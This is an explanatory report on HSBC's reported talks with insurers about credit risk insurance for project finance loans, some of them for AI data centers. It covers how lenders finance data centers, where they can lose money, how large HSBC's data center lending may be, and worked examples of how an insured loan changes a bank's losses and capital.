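# HSBC's plan to insure the credit risk on its data center loans

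## How banks lend to data centers and pass on the risk

Data centers are buildings that house the servers, networking equipment and cooling systems behind cloud computing and artificial intelligence. A large one costs billions of dollars. Banks lend part of the money and take on credit risk, which is the chance that a borrower fails to repay and the lender loses money. The Bloomberg journalists Duarte and Baigorri (2026) reported in *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* in late October that the London-based bank HSBC was in early talks with insurers about covering that risk on a series of loans, some of them for AI data centers. Their sources were unnamed, and the talks may not lead to a deal.

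### Expected spending and the turn to debt

*The cost of compute*, a widely quoted April 2025 report from the consulting firm McKinsey, forecast that data centers would cost $6.7 trillion worldwide by 2030, with $5.2 trillion for AI and $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing. The AI spending could range from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion, depending on how fast demand grows. About 60% of it would go to chips and other computing hardware, and the rest to power and cooling equipment, sites, and buildings.

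Newer estimates are larger. In September 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that cumulative investment in AI infrastructure could come close to $9 trillion by 2031, according to *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. The same month, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reported an estimate of $10.3 trillion through 2032. These totals cover different years and different kinds of spending, so only part of the increase from $6.7 trillion reflects higher forecasts. Goldman Sachs's forecasts are easier to compare because they cover the same period. Its analysts raised their forecast for 2025 through 2030 from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion after companies reported results for the first quarter of 2026, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026).

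Most of the demand comes from hyperscalers, companies with very large cloud computing networks, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They used to pay for data centers largely out of their own cash flow, but it no longer covers the cost. FactSet (2026) expected five of them to spend more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was -$42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 30, according to 冀 (2026), in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”*, and the company plans to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys.

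Hyperscalers often rent data centers from separate companies that carry the debt, because heavy debt on their own balance sheets would weaken the financial ratios on which their credit ratings depend. Morgan Stanley forecasts $2.9 trillion of data center spending through 2028 and expects outside investors and lenders to supply about $1.5 trillion of it.

Morgan Stanley expects the largest share of the debt, about $800 billion, to come from private credit, meaning funds that lend investors' money directly to companies. But banks have more at stake than their own data center loans suggest, because they also lend to the vehicles that private credit funds finance. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, identifies this lending as a way losses could spread.

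### A loan from start to finish

A data center campus that draws 200 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that such a campus costs about $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment. Hyperscalers tend to pay for the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders finance the building and power infrastructure, often covering 70% to 80% of their cost. For this campus, that would mean roughly $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion of debt.

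In project finance, the developer sets up a new company that owns only one project. Banks lend to that company and rely mainly on its future income for repayment. In its pure form, the loan is "non-recourse", meaning that if the project fails, lenders can seize its assets but cannot pursue the developer for the shortfall. Data center loans are not always fully non-recourse because so much money is spent before any rent comes in, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom* by the law firm Foley.

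Sometimes the future tenant also owns part of the project. Meta owned all of Hyperion, a project of about two gigawatts and $30 billion, before selling an 80% stake. Sharing ownership spreads the cost, but lenders still mainly want to know who will pay the rent and for how long.

During construction, the borrower draws the loan in stages as bills fall due. A bank construction loan typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points less than private credit, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*.

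Once the building is running, the tenant's rent services the debt. Hyperscalers frequently sign "triple-net" leases, under which they pay the property taxes, building insurance and maintenance on top of the base rent, so the landlord's income is fairly predictable. Lenders also control how the cash is used. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* lists protections including mandatory reserves, limits on payments to the owners, and "sweeps" that direct surplus cash to repaying the loan.

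Borrowers usually repay construction loans by refinancing rather than entirely from rent. The new long-term debt is cheaper, and its price depends mostly on the tenant's credit standing. Skadden's *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025) lists the common forms: term loans sold to a wide group of lenders, private placements with institutional investors, and asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from the rent. Developers can generally issue these bonds only after they have finished and leased the building, according to the Structured Finance Association's *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (2026). Until then, the construction lenders bear the development risk.

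According to Creditflux's *Debt options proliferate as lenders back data centres*, some banks bundle development loans and sell investors securities backed by them. The banks get their money back sooner and can lend again before the buildings are finished.

### Where the lender can lose money

A construction delay adds interest and wages, but the greater danger is that the tenant may have the right to cancel the lease if the developer misses the delivery date. Cleary Gottlieb warns that even delays outside the contractors' control can trigger that right and put at risk any rent guarantee from a hyperscaler. If the tenant cancelled, the lenders would have a claim on an unfinished building with no tenant.

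A lack of power can cause the same outcome in a building that is otherwise ready. American projects that began commercial operation in 2022 had requested a grid connection five years earlier, compared with less than three years for those that began in 2008. Cleary Gottlieb cites an estimated US power shortfall of 45 gigawatts through 2028, equal to the demand of 225 campuses of the size described above. Developers can build their own gas-fired plants, but these need air permits, and local opposition is growing. In July 2026, New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to one year.

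The risk of a loan also depends on the tenant. Many projects have only one, and a building designed around one company's needs may be hard to let to another. A lease with Microsoft is much safer for a lender than a lease with a "neocloud", a young company such as CoreWeave or Fluidstack that rents out computing power. Lenders to neocloud projects often want a stronger company to guarantee the rent. Google did so for TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that raised $3.2 billion from bond investors to expand a data center in New York State. Without a guarantee, the lender has to judge what the building would earn from another tenant. Even a strong tenant can leave when the lease ends, and A&O Shearman's *How data center financing rewrites the rulebook* names lease renewal as one of the main obstacles to refinancing.

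Chips lose value much faster than buildings. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, last around seven years on average, and some people in the industry think the figure could be as low as three, while the building around them can last for decades. This difference matters most when the chips are the collateral. *AI data centres put insurers' capacity and credit risk under stress test* (Recamara, 2026) describes one such case, an $8.5 billion deal that CoreWeave announced in March 2026.

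A lender that finances only the building and its power supply avoids the direct loss when chips become outdated, but new chips can still make the building obsolete. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of conventional servers might use 5 to 10 kilowatts and needs only air cooling, whereas a modern AI rack can use 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and increasingly needs liquid cooling. A tenant that is free to leave may prefer a newer building.

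The last danger comes at maturity, when the whole remaining loan falls due. A project that has collected all its rent on time can still default then if nobody will refinance the loan on terms it can afford. In the summer of 2026, PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reported that a researcher who had warned about the large volume of maturing data center debt now thought the danger had receded, because developers had found a new source of money in the bond market. But by late October, Duarte and Baigorri reported that yields on AI-related bonds and loans were rising sharply. Higher yields make refinancing more expensive, so developers may be less able to rely on the bond market than they seemed to be a few months earlier.

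### Why a bank keeps the loan and passes on some of the risk

A bank could avoid all of this by lending less, but turning down a loan may lose it other work from the same client. A developer or hyperscaler that borrows from a bank may also hire it to sell bonds, handle payments or advise on acquisitions. So it can make sense for the bank to keep the client and the loan, and pay someone else to bear part of any loss.

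One reason banks pass on the risk is that there are limits on how much they can lend to a single borrower or industry. International standards cap a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the funds best able to absorb losses. Banks also set their own, usually tighter, limits for individual clients and whole industries. Industry limits matter here because loans that look separate can go bad together. For example, a bank's loans to five project companies in five states might all depend on the same tenant. *The AI infrastructure debt complex* (2026) argues more broadly that institutional investors that own technology shares, private credit and data center debt may look diversified, but a growing part of what they own depends on the same demand for AI computing.

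Insurance can create room under such limits. Ryan Murphy, an underwriter at the American insurer The Hartford, says in its *Data Center Financing and Credit Protection* that banks can use an insurer's capacity to lend more on a single data center deal.

The other reason banks pass on risk is to free up regulatory capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that rules require a bank to have so that it can absorb losses. Riskier loans generally require more capital, and capital that supports one loan cannot support another. If a bank transfers enough of a loan's risk, its regulator may let it count less capital against that loan, and the bank can use the difference to support new lending. Whether the regulator allows this depends on the terms of the protection and on who provides it.

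A bank has four main ways to pass on the risk.

A bank can sell all or part of a data center loan to another bank or a fund. The buyer takes over the risk on whatever it buys, and the first bank gets cash that it can lend again. But the first bank gives up the interest on what it sells and perhaps some of its influence with the client.

A bank can buy a credit derivative, most often a credit default swap, in which the bank pays a regular fee and the other side pays out if a named company defaults. Swaps trade on large companies but rarely on a newly formed project company, so a bank would usually have to buy protection on the tenant instead. That would help if the tenant defaulted, but not if the building was finished late or had no power.

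With credit risk insurance (CRI), a bank pays premiums and an insurer covers an agreed percentage of losses on specific loans. For loans such as project finance, the industry calls this non-trade credit insurance, to distinguish it from the older business of covering unpaid trade invoices. The bank keeps the loan and the client but depends on the insurer to pay valid claims.

In a significant risk transfer (SRT), a bank keeps a pool of loans but pays investors regularly to take the first losses on it. The slice of the pool that absorbs those losses is called the first-loss tranche. Investors typically deposit cash or other liquid assets at the start, so the bank does not have to rely on their ability to pay later.

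HSBC has been exploring both credit risk insurance (CRI) and a significant risk transfer (SRT) for its data center loans. Both can pass on credit risk, but a CRI policy covers a share of the losses on loans the bank names, while an SRT covers the earliest losses across a whole pool of loans.

### Credit insurance and property insurance

Credit insurance pays the lender when a borrower fails to pay. Most reports about "data center insurance" are instead about property insurance, which covers the buildings and equipment against damage from fire, flood or wind.

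If a tenant leaves at the end of its lease and nobody replaces it, the property insurer owes nothing because the building is undamaged. If the project company then misses its loan payments, a credit insurer would owe the bank the agreed share of its loss. After a fire, the property insurer pays for repairs, and the credit insurer has to pay only if the project company still defaults.

Property insurers and insurers that protect lenders against default are easy to confuse because both worry about having too much at stake in one place. Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher, speaking about property cover, said that in 2023 it was nearly impossible to insure a $20 billion campus reasonably, but that by 2026 such requests had become a "weekly conversation". In the same article, Alex Wolfson of Marsh, another broker, said that insurers protecting lenders against default were starting to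 reach their limits. Marsh also runs a facility that offers up to $2.7 billion of cover for data center construction in the UK and Europe, but a bank could not use it to insure itself against a borrower's default.

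## What HSBC discussed with insurers in October 2026

The people who described HSBC's talks with insurers to Duarte and Baigorri asked for anonymity because the talks were private. The trade publication Insurance Journal ran a widely read copy of the story just before 8 a.m. London time on October 30. Bloomberg had published the original by October 29, the date on Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026), a summary on an insurance news site that links to a copy on Bloomberg Law. The HSBC story also mentions Barclays' search for cover, so it probably came out after Duarte and Shaw's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026), which Insurance Journal posted around midday on October 29.

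### Which loans the talks covered

HSBC had previously sounded out insurers about covering a different portfolio, made up entirely of data center loans. Duarte and Baigorri do not say when this happened. The October talks concerned a series of project finance deals, only some of which were related to AI.

Project finance also pays for power stations, wind farms, toll roads and ports, so the other loans in the series could be for very different things. Bloomberg's sources did not describe them or say how much of the total was for AI. "AI infrastructure" usually means data centers, but it could include a power plant that supplies one.

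Only the earlier assessment was limited to data center loans, but the headlines don't make this clear. Bloomberg's refers to "data center debt" and Beinsure's to "AI data center loans". Both descriptions fit some of the loans, but someone who saw only the headlines would reasonably assume that HSBC wanted to insure just data center loans.

Neither HSBC nor Bloomberg's sources explained why the bank went from one group of loans to the other. Nobody has reported how insurers responded to the data center portfolio. HSBC may have dropped the plan to insure that portfolio, or may still be considering it alongside the newer plan.

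The form of the insurance may also have changed. When a bank offers insurers separate deals, an insurer can usually accept some and turn down others. A single policy on a portfolio would cover all the loans on the same terms. It is unclear whether HSBC wanted one policy or several in October.

### HSBC's reply

An HSBC representative told Bloomberg that the plans were part of the bank's normal portfolio management and that its exposure to data centers was small. Bloomberg paraphrased the reply, so the exact wording is not public.

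Portfolio management here means adjusting the mix of risks a bank carries, for example by selling some loans and buying protection on others. Duarte and Shaw write that banks often use credit risk insurance for this purpose, so HSBC's description is plausible. But it is general enough to fit either a routine renewal of existing cover or a new effort to reduce the bank's exposure to AI.

Still, the reply is useful evidence, because by calling the plans normal, HSBC came close to confirming that they existed, although it did not confirm any details. It could have denied the story or refused to discuss it. In September, a spokesperson declined to comment when Bloomberg reported that HSBC was discussing a significant risk transfer (SRT) on more than $1 billion of loans for data centers and other AI infrastructure, according to 信報. Barclays declined to comment on its own talks with insurers.

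The bank's chief financial officer, Pam Kaur, had also said on an earnings call that week that HSBC was "not a big player at all" in US data center lending, and that the same was true in Asia. A bank with a small overall exposure can still want insurance, because a few large loans can bring it close to its limit for a single client.

### Which insurers took part

Nobody has publicly identified any insurer in HSBC's talks. Beinsure notes that the size and price of the possible deals are also undisclosed. Bloomberg did not report what share of the losses the insurers would cover, how many HSBC had approached, or whether the bank was using a broker.

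These gaps make it impossible to say how much risk HSBC might pass on. Suppose the series came to $2 billion and AI projects made up a quarter of it. A policy covering half the losses on every loan would then protect HSBC on $250 million of AI lending. If AI projects made up three quarters of the series, the figure would be $750 million. Both cases fit what Bloomberg reported, as would much smaller or larger totals.

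The participants in the discussions are unknown, but banks generally buy this cover in a specialist market called credit and political risk insurance. Some of the sellers are large groups that offer many other types of insurance, such as The Hartford, whose credit and political risk team considers data center project loans. Ryan Murphy, an underwriter on the team, works in London.

Murphy has described some of what the team considers before covering a loan. Regulation, inflation and supply chains can all affect whether a project can repay. In developing countries, a new government might impose taxes or stop a development. Murphy also said that the team was "more cautious" about data centers that would host AI and was still working out how to support such deals. The article is undated, but its footnotes cite nothing later than 2023, so The Hartford may well have changed its approach since.

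Syndicates at Lloyd's of London also write credit risk insurance. Lloyd's is a marketplace rather than a single insurer, and each syndicate has its own financial backers and a managing company that decides which risks to accept. Several syndicates can share one policy, which helps when a loan is too large for any of them to cover alone. Most specialist credit insurers mainly cover unpaid trade invoices, but some also insure bank loans.

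Banks often reach these insurers through a broker, who typically sends underwriters a summary of the loan. Interested underwriters reply with a provisional price and the amount they might cover, then study the loan in detail before committing. For a large loan, the broker may have to combine commitments from several insurers. HSBC's "preliminary" discussions could have taken place at any point before insurers committed.

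Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, arranges credit risk insurance for project finance, including data center deals, according to Duarte and Johnson (2026) in *Marsh Says Fed Should Ease Up on Banks That Insure AI Loans*. Marsh and The Hartford are both known to do this kind of business, but that does not show that either took part in HSBC's talks.

The names may never become public, even if HSBC buys the insurance. Policies on bank loans usually restrict what the bank can disclose, partly because a borrower who knows that an insurer will cover the loss may have less reason to prioritize repayment.

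### How reliable the report is

The specific details about the talks all come from Bloomberg. Insurance Journal republished its story, and Beinsure summarized it, crediting Bloomberg. Neither article adds a new source, so they make the plan look more widely confirmed than it is.

Bloomberg cited "people", so it had at least two sources, but it did not say whether they worked for HSBC, an insurer or a broker. Someone at an insurer might know which loans HSBC had shown to that firm, but not what the bank had shown to others or whether its managers were committed to the idea. Someone at HSBC would probably know more about the bank's intentions, but could also have an interest in how the plan came across.

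Even so, HSBC very likely talked to insurers about project finance loans. Esteban Duarte had also co-written the story about Barclays and was clearly following this market, and HSBC treated the plans as real in its reply. Which loans they discussed is less certain, because only the unnamed sources described them. The evidence gives little idea of how likely a deal was.

### What happened after October 30

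As of early December 2026, news searches turned up no announcement that HSBC had bought the insurance, no denial from the bank, and no account of the talks by a news organization with its own sources. Because these policies are so private, HSBC could have signed one without anybody reporting it.

The last known mention of the plan came on November 12, when Duarte and Johnson described Barclays' search for cover on more than $10 billion of data center debt and added that HSBC "has explored a similar transaction". They did not say whether HSBC's talks were continuing. "Similar" is a little misleading if it refers to the October talks, since only some of those loans were connected to AI. It fits the earlier data center portfolio better.

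The same day, Bloomberg also reported that HSBC was planning two SRTs to pass on risk from a much larger group of loans. According to now財經's *滙控擬藉兩宗SRT對沖546億企業貸款風險*, which relayed the story in Hong Kong, the deals would cover about $7 billion of lending to large companies, with about $3 billion in the United States and $4 billion in the Asia-Pacific region. HSBC declined to comment. Neither deal involves insurance, and now財經 does not describe the loans as data center lending, so the deals are not a continuation of the October talks. But they lend some support to HSBC's claim that it was doing normal portfolio management, because they suggest that the bank was managing risk across its corporate lending and not just reacting to worries about AI.

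Those worries were growing, though. Katharine Braddick heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises HSBC and other UK banks. In *Top UK Regulator Says Banks Are Trimming AI Risk as Alarm Grows* (Noonan, 2026), an interview published on November 10, she said that banks were all asking themselves whether to reduce their exposure to AI and were becoming choosier about clients. The Bank of England had questioned lenders extensively and had not found that they would amplify an AI shock. It had no current plans to use capital rules to push them into cutting back. Braddick's comments suggest that many of HSBC's competitors were reconsidering the same kind of risk, but she was describing UK banks in general, so the interview doesn't establish why HSBC approached insurers.

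## How large HSBC's data center lending is

The best available figure for HSBC's data center lending is just over $1 billion, the size of one pool of loans on which the bank has been trying to arrange a significant risk transfer (SRT). That is about 0.1% of HSBC's total customer lending. Neither the news reports on HSBC's hedging plans nor its *3Q 2026 update* (2026), a summary of its results published on October 27, gives a total for data center lending. The total is probably higher than the $1 billion pool, but it is hard to say by how much.

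### What the finance chief said

Pam Kaur said on an earnings call in the week of the results that HSBC was "not a big player at all" in US or Asian data center lending. Duarte and Baigorri also quote her as saying this lending was "not a significant part of our growth story".

The Chinese newswire Cailianshe reported that she had called the bank's data center lending "very small". Its report is a single sentence in Chinese, so the quoted words are a translation and may not be exactly what she said. Cailianshe didn't say where she made the remark, but it was probably on the call with analysts, which HSBC had scheduled for 7:45 a.m. London time, about an hour before the report appeared. Neither Cailianshe nor Bloomberg reported the question she was answering.

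The missing question matters because her phrases refer to different things. "Not a big player" compares HSBC with other lenders, while "very small" most likely compares its data center loans with the rest of its lending. The remark about growth is partly about the bank's plans, and a bank can have a large amount of lending in a business it doesn't intend to expand.

None of these phrases rules out several billion dollars of loans. A bank that supplied 1% of the $1.5 trillion Morgan Stanley expects from outside investors and lenders, or $15 billion, could still fairly say it was not a big player.

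Kaur's quoted remarks mention the US and Asia but leave out other places where HSBC does a lot of business. The UK is one of the bank's two home markets, and it also lends in continental Europe and the Middle East. HSBC's statement to Bloomberg about its insurance talks described its exposure to data centers as small without naming a region.

Still, the finance chief's comments on the earnings call deserve more weight than an ordinary press statement, because investors rely on them and a seriously misleading answer could bring legal trouble. So HSBC is unlikely to be one of the largest data center lenders.

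Her remark about growth also fits what the bank said earlier in the year. On HSBC's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, chief executive Georges Elhedery said loans had grown by $55 billion in a year, and pointed to better demand in Hong Kong and strong growth in the UK. British mortgages alone had grown by $10 billion, roughly ten times the size of the SRT pool.

### The $1 billion minimum

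HSBC has been working on an SRT tied to more than $1 billion of what Duarte and Baigorri call "data center-linked loans". A bank normally keeps the loans whose risk it transfers through an SRT, so if their description is right, HSBC has at least $1 billion of this lending.

To see how much that is for HSBC, it helps to compare it with the bank's total lending to customers. The third-quarter update has a total for deposits ($1.8 trillion) but not for loans. Elhedery's growth figures are enough for an estimate, though. If an increase of $55 billion was growth of 6%, then:

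- Loans a year earlier: $55 billion ÷ 0.06 = about $917 billion
- Loans in mid-2026: $917 billion + $55 billion = about $972 billion
- The SRT pool as a share of loans: $1 billion ÷ $972 billion = about 0.10%

The 6% is rounded, so the real total could be anywhere from about $0.9 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The pool is roughly 0.1% of that total in either case, and about 0.03% of all HSBC's assets, which were $3,445 billion at the end of September.

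A loss on the pool would hurt HSBC but not endanger it. The bank made a pre-tax profit of $9.6 billion in the third quarter and set aside $800 million for expected credit losses, according to KSL's *HSBC's third-quarter revenue misses estimates, shares slide*, a Reuters story. If every loan in a $1 billion pool failed and HSBC recovered nothing, the loss would equal about a tenth of that quarter's profit. Lenders usually recover something, so the loss would probably be smaller even in a very bad outcome.

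But $1 billion is also small for this market. The 200-megawatt campus described earlier would need roughly $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion of debt, about twice the whole pool. A bank could reach $1 billion with a few loans.

HSBC's total data center lending is probably larger than the pool. A bank chooses which loans to put into an SRT, and it may leave out loans that investors dislike, loans whose terms make a transfer difficult, and loans so safe that protection isn't worth the price. It may also include only part of each loan. If HSBC put half of every data center loan into the pool, its data center lending would be at least $2 billion.

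The $1 billion minimum is also a little uncertain, because 信報 described the pool as including other AI infrastructure. If some of the money went to power plants or other equipment, the data center loans alone could total less than that. The pool may also include money HSBC has promised but not yet paid out.

Bloomberg's sources gave no amount for the loans that HSBC discussed with insurers. Some of those loans may already be in the SRT pool, so adding them to the pool's total could count them twice. A bank can ask insurers and SRT investors about the same loans and then choose the better offer.

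Another way to raise the minimum is to look for data center loans that publicly name HSBC as a lender. But announcements often give the size of the whole loan and a list of banks, not how much each bank lent. If HSBC and seven other banks shared a $2 billion loan equally, each would have $250 million at first, and some might sell most of their share to other lenders within months. Counting the full $2 billion as HSBC's would greatly overstate its lending, and even $250 million could soon be out of date.

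A total in the low billions would fit the size of the pool and Kaur's remarks. A larger total might fit too, but the larger it is, the harder it is to reconcile with her remarks. At $10 billion, data center loans would make up about 1% of HSBC's customer loans and would about equal the amount of such debt that Barclays wants to insure.

### What counts as a data center loan

The total also depends on what HSBC counts. For example, a bank might have lent $1 billion to data center projects, promised them another $1.5 billion, lent $2 billion to hyperscalers for general use, and lent $500 million to private credit funds that own data center debt. It could truthfully report data center lending of $1 billion or exposure of $5 billion.

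The narrowest count includes only money that project companies have already borrowed. It is the easiest to check, but it understates the risk during construction. A bank that agrees to lend $300 million may have lent only $60 million after the first year. It usually has to lend the other $240 million if the borrower meets the conditions, so its possible loss is closer to $300 million. In a building boom, many projects are at an early stage, so the money banks have promised but not yet lent can easily exceed the money they have lent.

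This also affects the 0.1% estimate, because HSBC's total for customer loans covers only money that customers have borrowed. If the SRT pool includes money HSBC has promised but not yet lent, the share already lent is lower than 0.1%.

General loans to hyperscalers are harder to classify. When a bank lends to Microsoft or Amazon, the company can spend the money on data centers, salaries or share buybacks. The bank has a claim on the whole company and doesn't depend on the rent from one building, so it has reason to leave the loan out of its data center total. But if the bank has also financed a building that Microsoft rents, financial trouble at Microsoft could cause losses on both loans. A total that left out the general loan would then understate the bank's exposure to Microsoft.

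Banks can classify even project loans differently. One bank might class a data center loan as commercial property because the borrower is a landlord, while another might class it as infrastructure because it is project financing. A loan to a gas-fired plant that supplies a single data center campus could count as energy lending, although the plant might have few other customers if the campus closed.

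The heading that loans are counted under may help explain why HSBC's executives have sounded so different on this subject. At the *Goldman Sachs European Financials Conference* (2026) in June, Elhedery called HSBC "a big infrastructure financing house". He was explaining how the bank could help clients become more resilient, and he mentioned data storage, logistics and power generation. Kaur's remarks four months later make HSBC sound like a minor data center lender. Both can be right, because a bank can lend heavily for infrastructure but very little for data centers. But Elhedery's comment shows that HSBC sees data storage as part of a business it wants, and some loans in that business might not appear in a narrow data center total.

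### Loans to private credit funds and other non-banks

HSBC could also lose money on data centers it has never lent to, through its loans to private credit funds. If one of these funds lends to a data center that fails, the fund may struggle to repay HSBC.

The bank has some protection because the fund's investors lose money first. If a fund owns $1 billion of data center loans, funded with $400 million from its investors and $600 million borrowed from a bank against the loans, the loans would have to lose more than 40% of their value before the collateral was worth less than the bank's loan. Lending to the fund is therefore safer than lending directly to the same projects, but the bank still depends on data centers being able to pay their debts.

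In July 2026, HSBC decided to stop renewing some of its riskier lending to private credit funds. This part of its exposure should shrink as the loans mature and the funds repay them or find other lenders. The decision does not show that HSBC was worried about data centers in particular.

HSBC's lending to non-bank financial companies also showed signs of strain. These companies can include private credit funds, insurers, hedge funds and consumer finance companies. Mok (2026), in *HSBC's higher-risk NBFI loans nearly double*, reported in August that HSBC's "Stage 2" exposures to them had risen by 81%, as another $1.8 billion crossed the bank's risk thresholds.

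Stage 2 is an accounting category for loans that have become significantly riskier since the bank made them, even if the borrower is still paying on time. The bank has to set aside money for the losses it expects over the whole life of a Stage 2 loan, not just those from a default in the next 12 months. If the $1.8 billion accounted for the entire increase, the Stage 2 total would have risen from about $2.2 billion to $4 billion.

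Mok's figures can't be used to estimate HSBC's data center lending, because they cover a whole class of borrowers and don't connect the increase to AI. The borrowers could have run into trouble over property, consumer loans or something else. To know how much of the lending depends on data centers, HSBC would need to examine the loans each fund owns. Funds may give their banks that information, but outsiders rarely see it.

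### What would settle the question

The most useful disclosure would be a table showing how much HSBC had lent to data center projects on a given date and how much more it had promised. The bank would need to explain whether the amounts included power plants and other supporting infrastructure. It should also report them before subtracting any insurance or SRT, because the amounts after protection could fall even if HSBC's lending had not changed.

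General loans to hyperscalers and loans to private credit funds that hold data center debt would need to be listed separately from the project loans. Combining them would overstate HSBC's exposure, but omitting them would hide some of the ways it could lose money.

HSBC could publish such a table in its annual report or in its Pillar 3 reports, which banking rules require and which describe its risks and capital in detail. But the standard Pillar 3 tables sort loans by broad industry, such as real estate or information and communication, and don't show how much of that lending is for data centers. HSBC would have to publish the breakdown voluntarily or at its regulator's request.

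## How insuring a loan changes a bank's losses and capital

Insurance could affect both HSBC's losses and the capital it needs. Suppose a bank lends $500 million to a data center project and insures 60% of the loan.

### From a missed payment to a settled claim

The policy specifies the loan and the insured percentage, so the insurer's share here is at most $300 million. Insurers usually want the bank to keep a share of the risk, because a bank with its own money at risk has more reason to choose borrowers carefully and pursue them if they don't pay. The 60% figure is realistic, since one of Duarte and Shaw's sources said that Barclays wanted insurers to cover more than half of the credit risk on some of its loans.

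If the tenant leaves and the project company misses a payment, the bank notifies the insurer and a waiting period begins, often lasting several months. Some defaults are resolved during this period because the owners put in more money or the lenders agree to new terms. If the debt is still unpaid when the period ends, the bank can claim. Some policies then pay the insured share of the whole debt at once, while others pay it on the original repayment schedule.

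In the example, the insurer pays 60% of the full $500 million at once, or $300 million. The bank later sells the data center for $325 million after costs and passes 60% of that, $195 million, to the insurer. The final losses are:

- Total: $500 million − $325 million = $175 million, or 35% of the loan
- Insurer: $300 million − $195 million = $105 million
- Bank: $200 million − $130 million = $70 million

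Without insurance, the bank would have lost the full $175 million. It would also have had to wait for the sale to get any money back, which could take years for a building designed around one tenant.

A bank that has already received $300 million might prefer a quick sale, while the insurer might want to wait for a new tenant and a better price. Policies therefore often require the bank to consult the insurer, or get its consent, before making major decisions about the recovery.

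### The capital calculation

Most insured loans never default, so for much of the time the main benefit to the bank is lower capital requirements. Regulators set these against risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are a bank's exposures multiplied by percentages that reflect their risk. If a policy qualifies, the bank can use the insurer's percentage in place of the borrower's for the insured part of the loan:

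RWA = E × [(1 − c) × w_borrower + c × w_insurer]

- E is the size of the loan, here $500 million.
- c is the insured share, here 0.6.
- w_borrower is the risk weight of the borrower, here 100%.
- w_insurer is the risk weight of the insurer, here 50%.

Insurance reduces RWA from $500 million to $500 million × (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50%) = $350 million. A bank that wants capital equal to 14% of its RWA would need $49 million instead of $70 million, so the policy frees $21 million of capital.

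The 14% is the bottom of HSBC's own target range and is higher than the regulatory minimum. The risk weights come from the Basel standards, the international rules on bank capital. Under the standardized approach, which uses weights set by regulators, an insurer rated AA- or better has a risk weight of 20%, one in the A range has 50% and one in the BBB range has 75%.

A project finance loan without its own credit rating gets 130% before the project is operational and 100% afterward. The weight can fall to 80% for a high-quality operational project. For the example loan, the capital freed would be:

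| Project's risk weight | Insurer at 20% | Insurer at 50% | Insurer at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (high-quality, operational) | $25.2 million | $12.6 million | $2.1 million |
| 100% (operational) | $33.6 million | $21.0 million | $10.5 million |
| 130% (pre-operational) | $46.2 million | $33.6 million | $23.1 million |

Under these rules, a project that has opened counts as "operational" only if its cash flow covers its remaining contractual obligations and its long-term debt is falling. To count as high-quality, it needs further protections for lenders, including dependable contracted income from a creditworthy main customer. A finished data center leased long-term to Microsoft might qualify, but one that a neocloud rents without a guarantee probably would not.

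So insurance frees the most capital during construction, which is also when a delay could cause the project to lose its tenant. Insurers may charge more for that risk or refuse to cover it.

### Whether the premium is worth paying

Assume the premium is 0.8% a year of the insured amount, or $2.4 million. That is also an invented figure.

If the borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, the expected loss on the insured part is 1% × 35% × $300 million, or $1.05 million a year. The bank's annual premium is $1.35 million more than that. Insurers need this margin to cover their costs and make a profit. In return, the bank gets protection from a rare but large loss and the use of $21 million of capital. If the chance of default were about 2.3% a year, the expected loss would equal the premium, and the bank would get the capital relief at no net cost.

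The effect on profit is easier to see if the loan earns the bank 2% a year after the cost of funding it. Before tax and other expenses, the annual figures are:

| | Uninsured | 60% insured |
|---|---|---|
| Income after funding costs | $10.00 million | $10.00 million |
| Premium | None | $2.40 million |
| Expected loss left with the bank | $1.75 million | $0.70 million |
| Profit | $8.25 million | $6.90 million |
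| Capital needed | $70 million | $49 million |
| Profit as a share of capital | 11.8% | 14.1% |

Insurance lowers the bank's profit on the loan but raises its profit per dollar of capital. Whether the bank gains overall depends on how it uses the $21 million of capital that the insurance frees. That is enough to support another $150 million loan of the same kind, which would earn about $2.5 million a year if uninsured. The two loans together would make a profit of about $9.4 million a year on the original $70 million of capital.

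If the bank can't find another good loan to make, it has given up $1.35 million of expected profit for protection. That may still be sensible, especially if the bank is close to its limit on exposure to one client.

### Which policies count

A policy can protect a bank from losses without reducing its capital requirement. It reduces the requirement only if it meets the conditions the Basel standards set for guarantees, which UK rules follow closely.

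The insurer must be an eligible provider, and insurers generally qualify if a regulator supervises their finances in line with international norms. The cover reduces the capital the bank must hold only if the insurer's risk weight is lower than the borrower's. A policy from a BBB-rated insurer would therefore free almost no capital on a loan to a high-quality project, as the table of capital freed shows.

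The cover must also be unconditional, which means the policy cannot contain a condition outside the bank's control that might let the insurer avoid paying promptly after the borrower defaults. For example, a clause that excused the insurer if the local power company failed to connect the site could disqualify the policy. The policy can still impose duties that the bank controls, such as paying the premium on time. The insurer also cannot have the right to cancel the cover because the borrower's finances have worsened.

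The bank reduces the capital it holds against the loan as soon as the cover begins, years before anyone knows whether the insurer will pay. If the policy then turned out not to apply, the example bank would face a $175 million loss with $49 million of capital behind the loan instead of $70 million.

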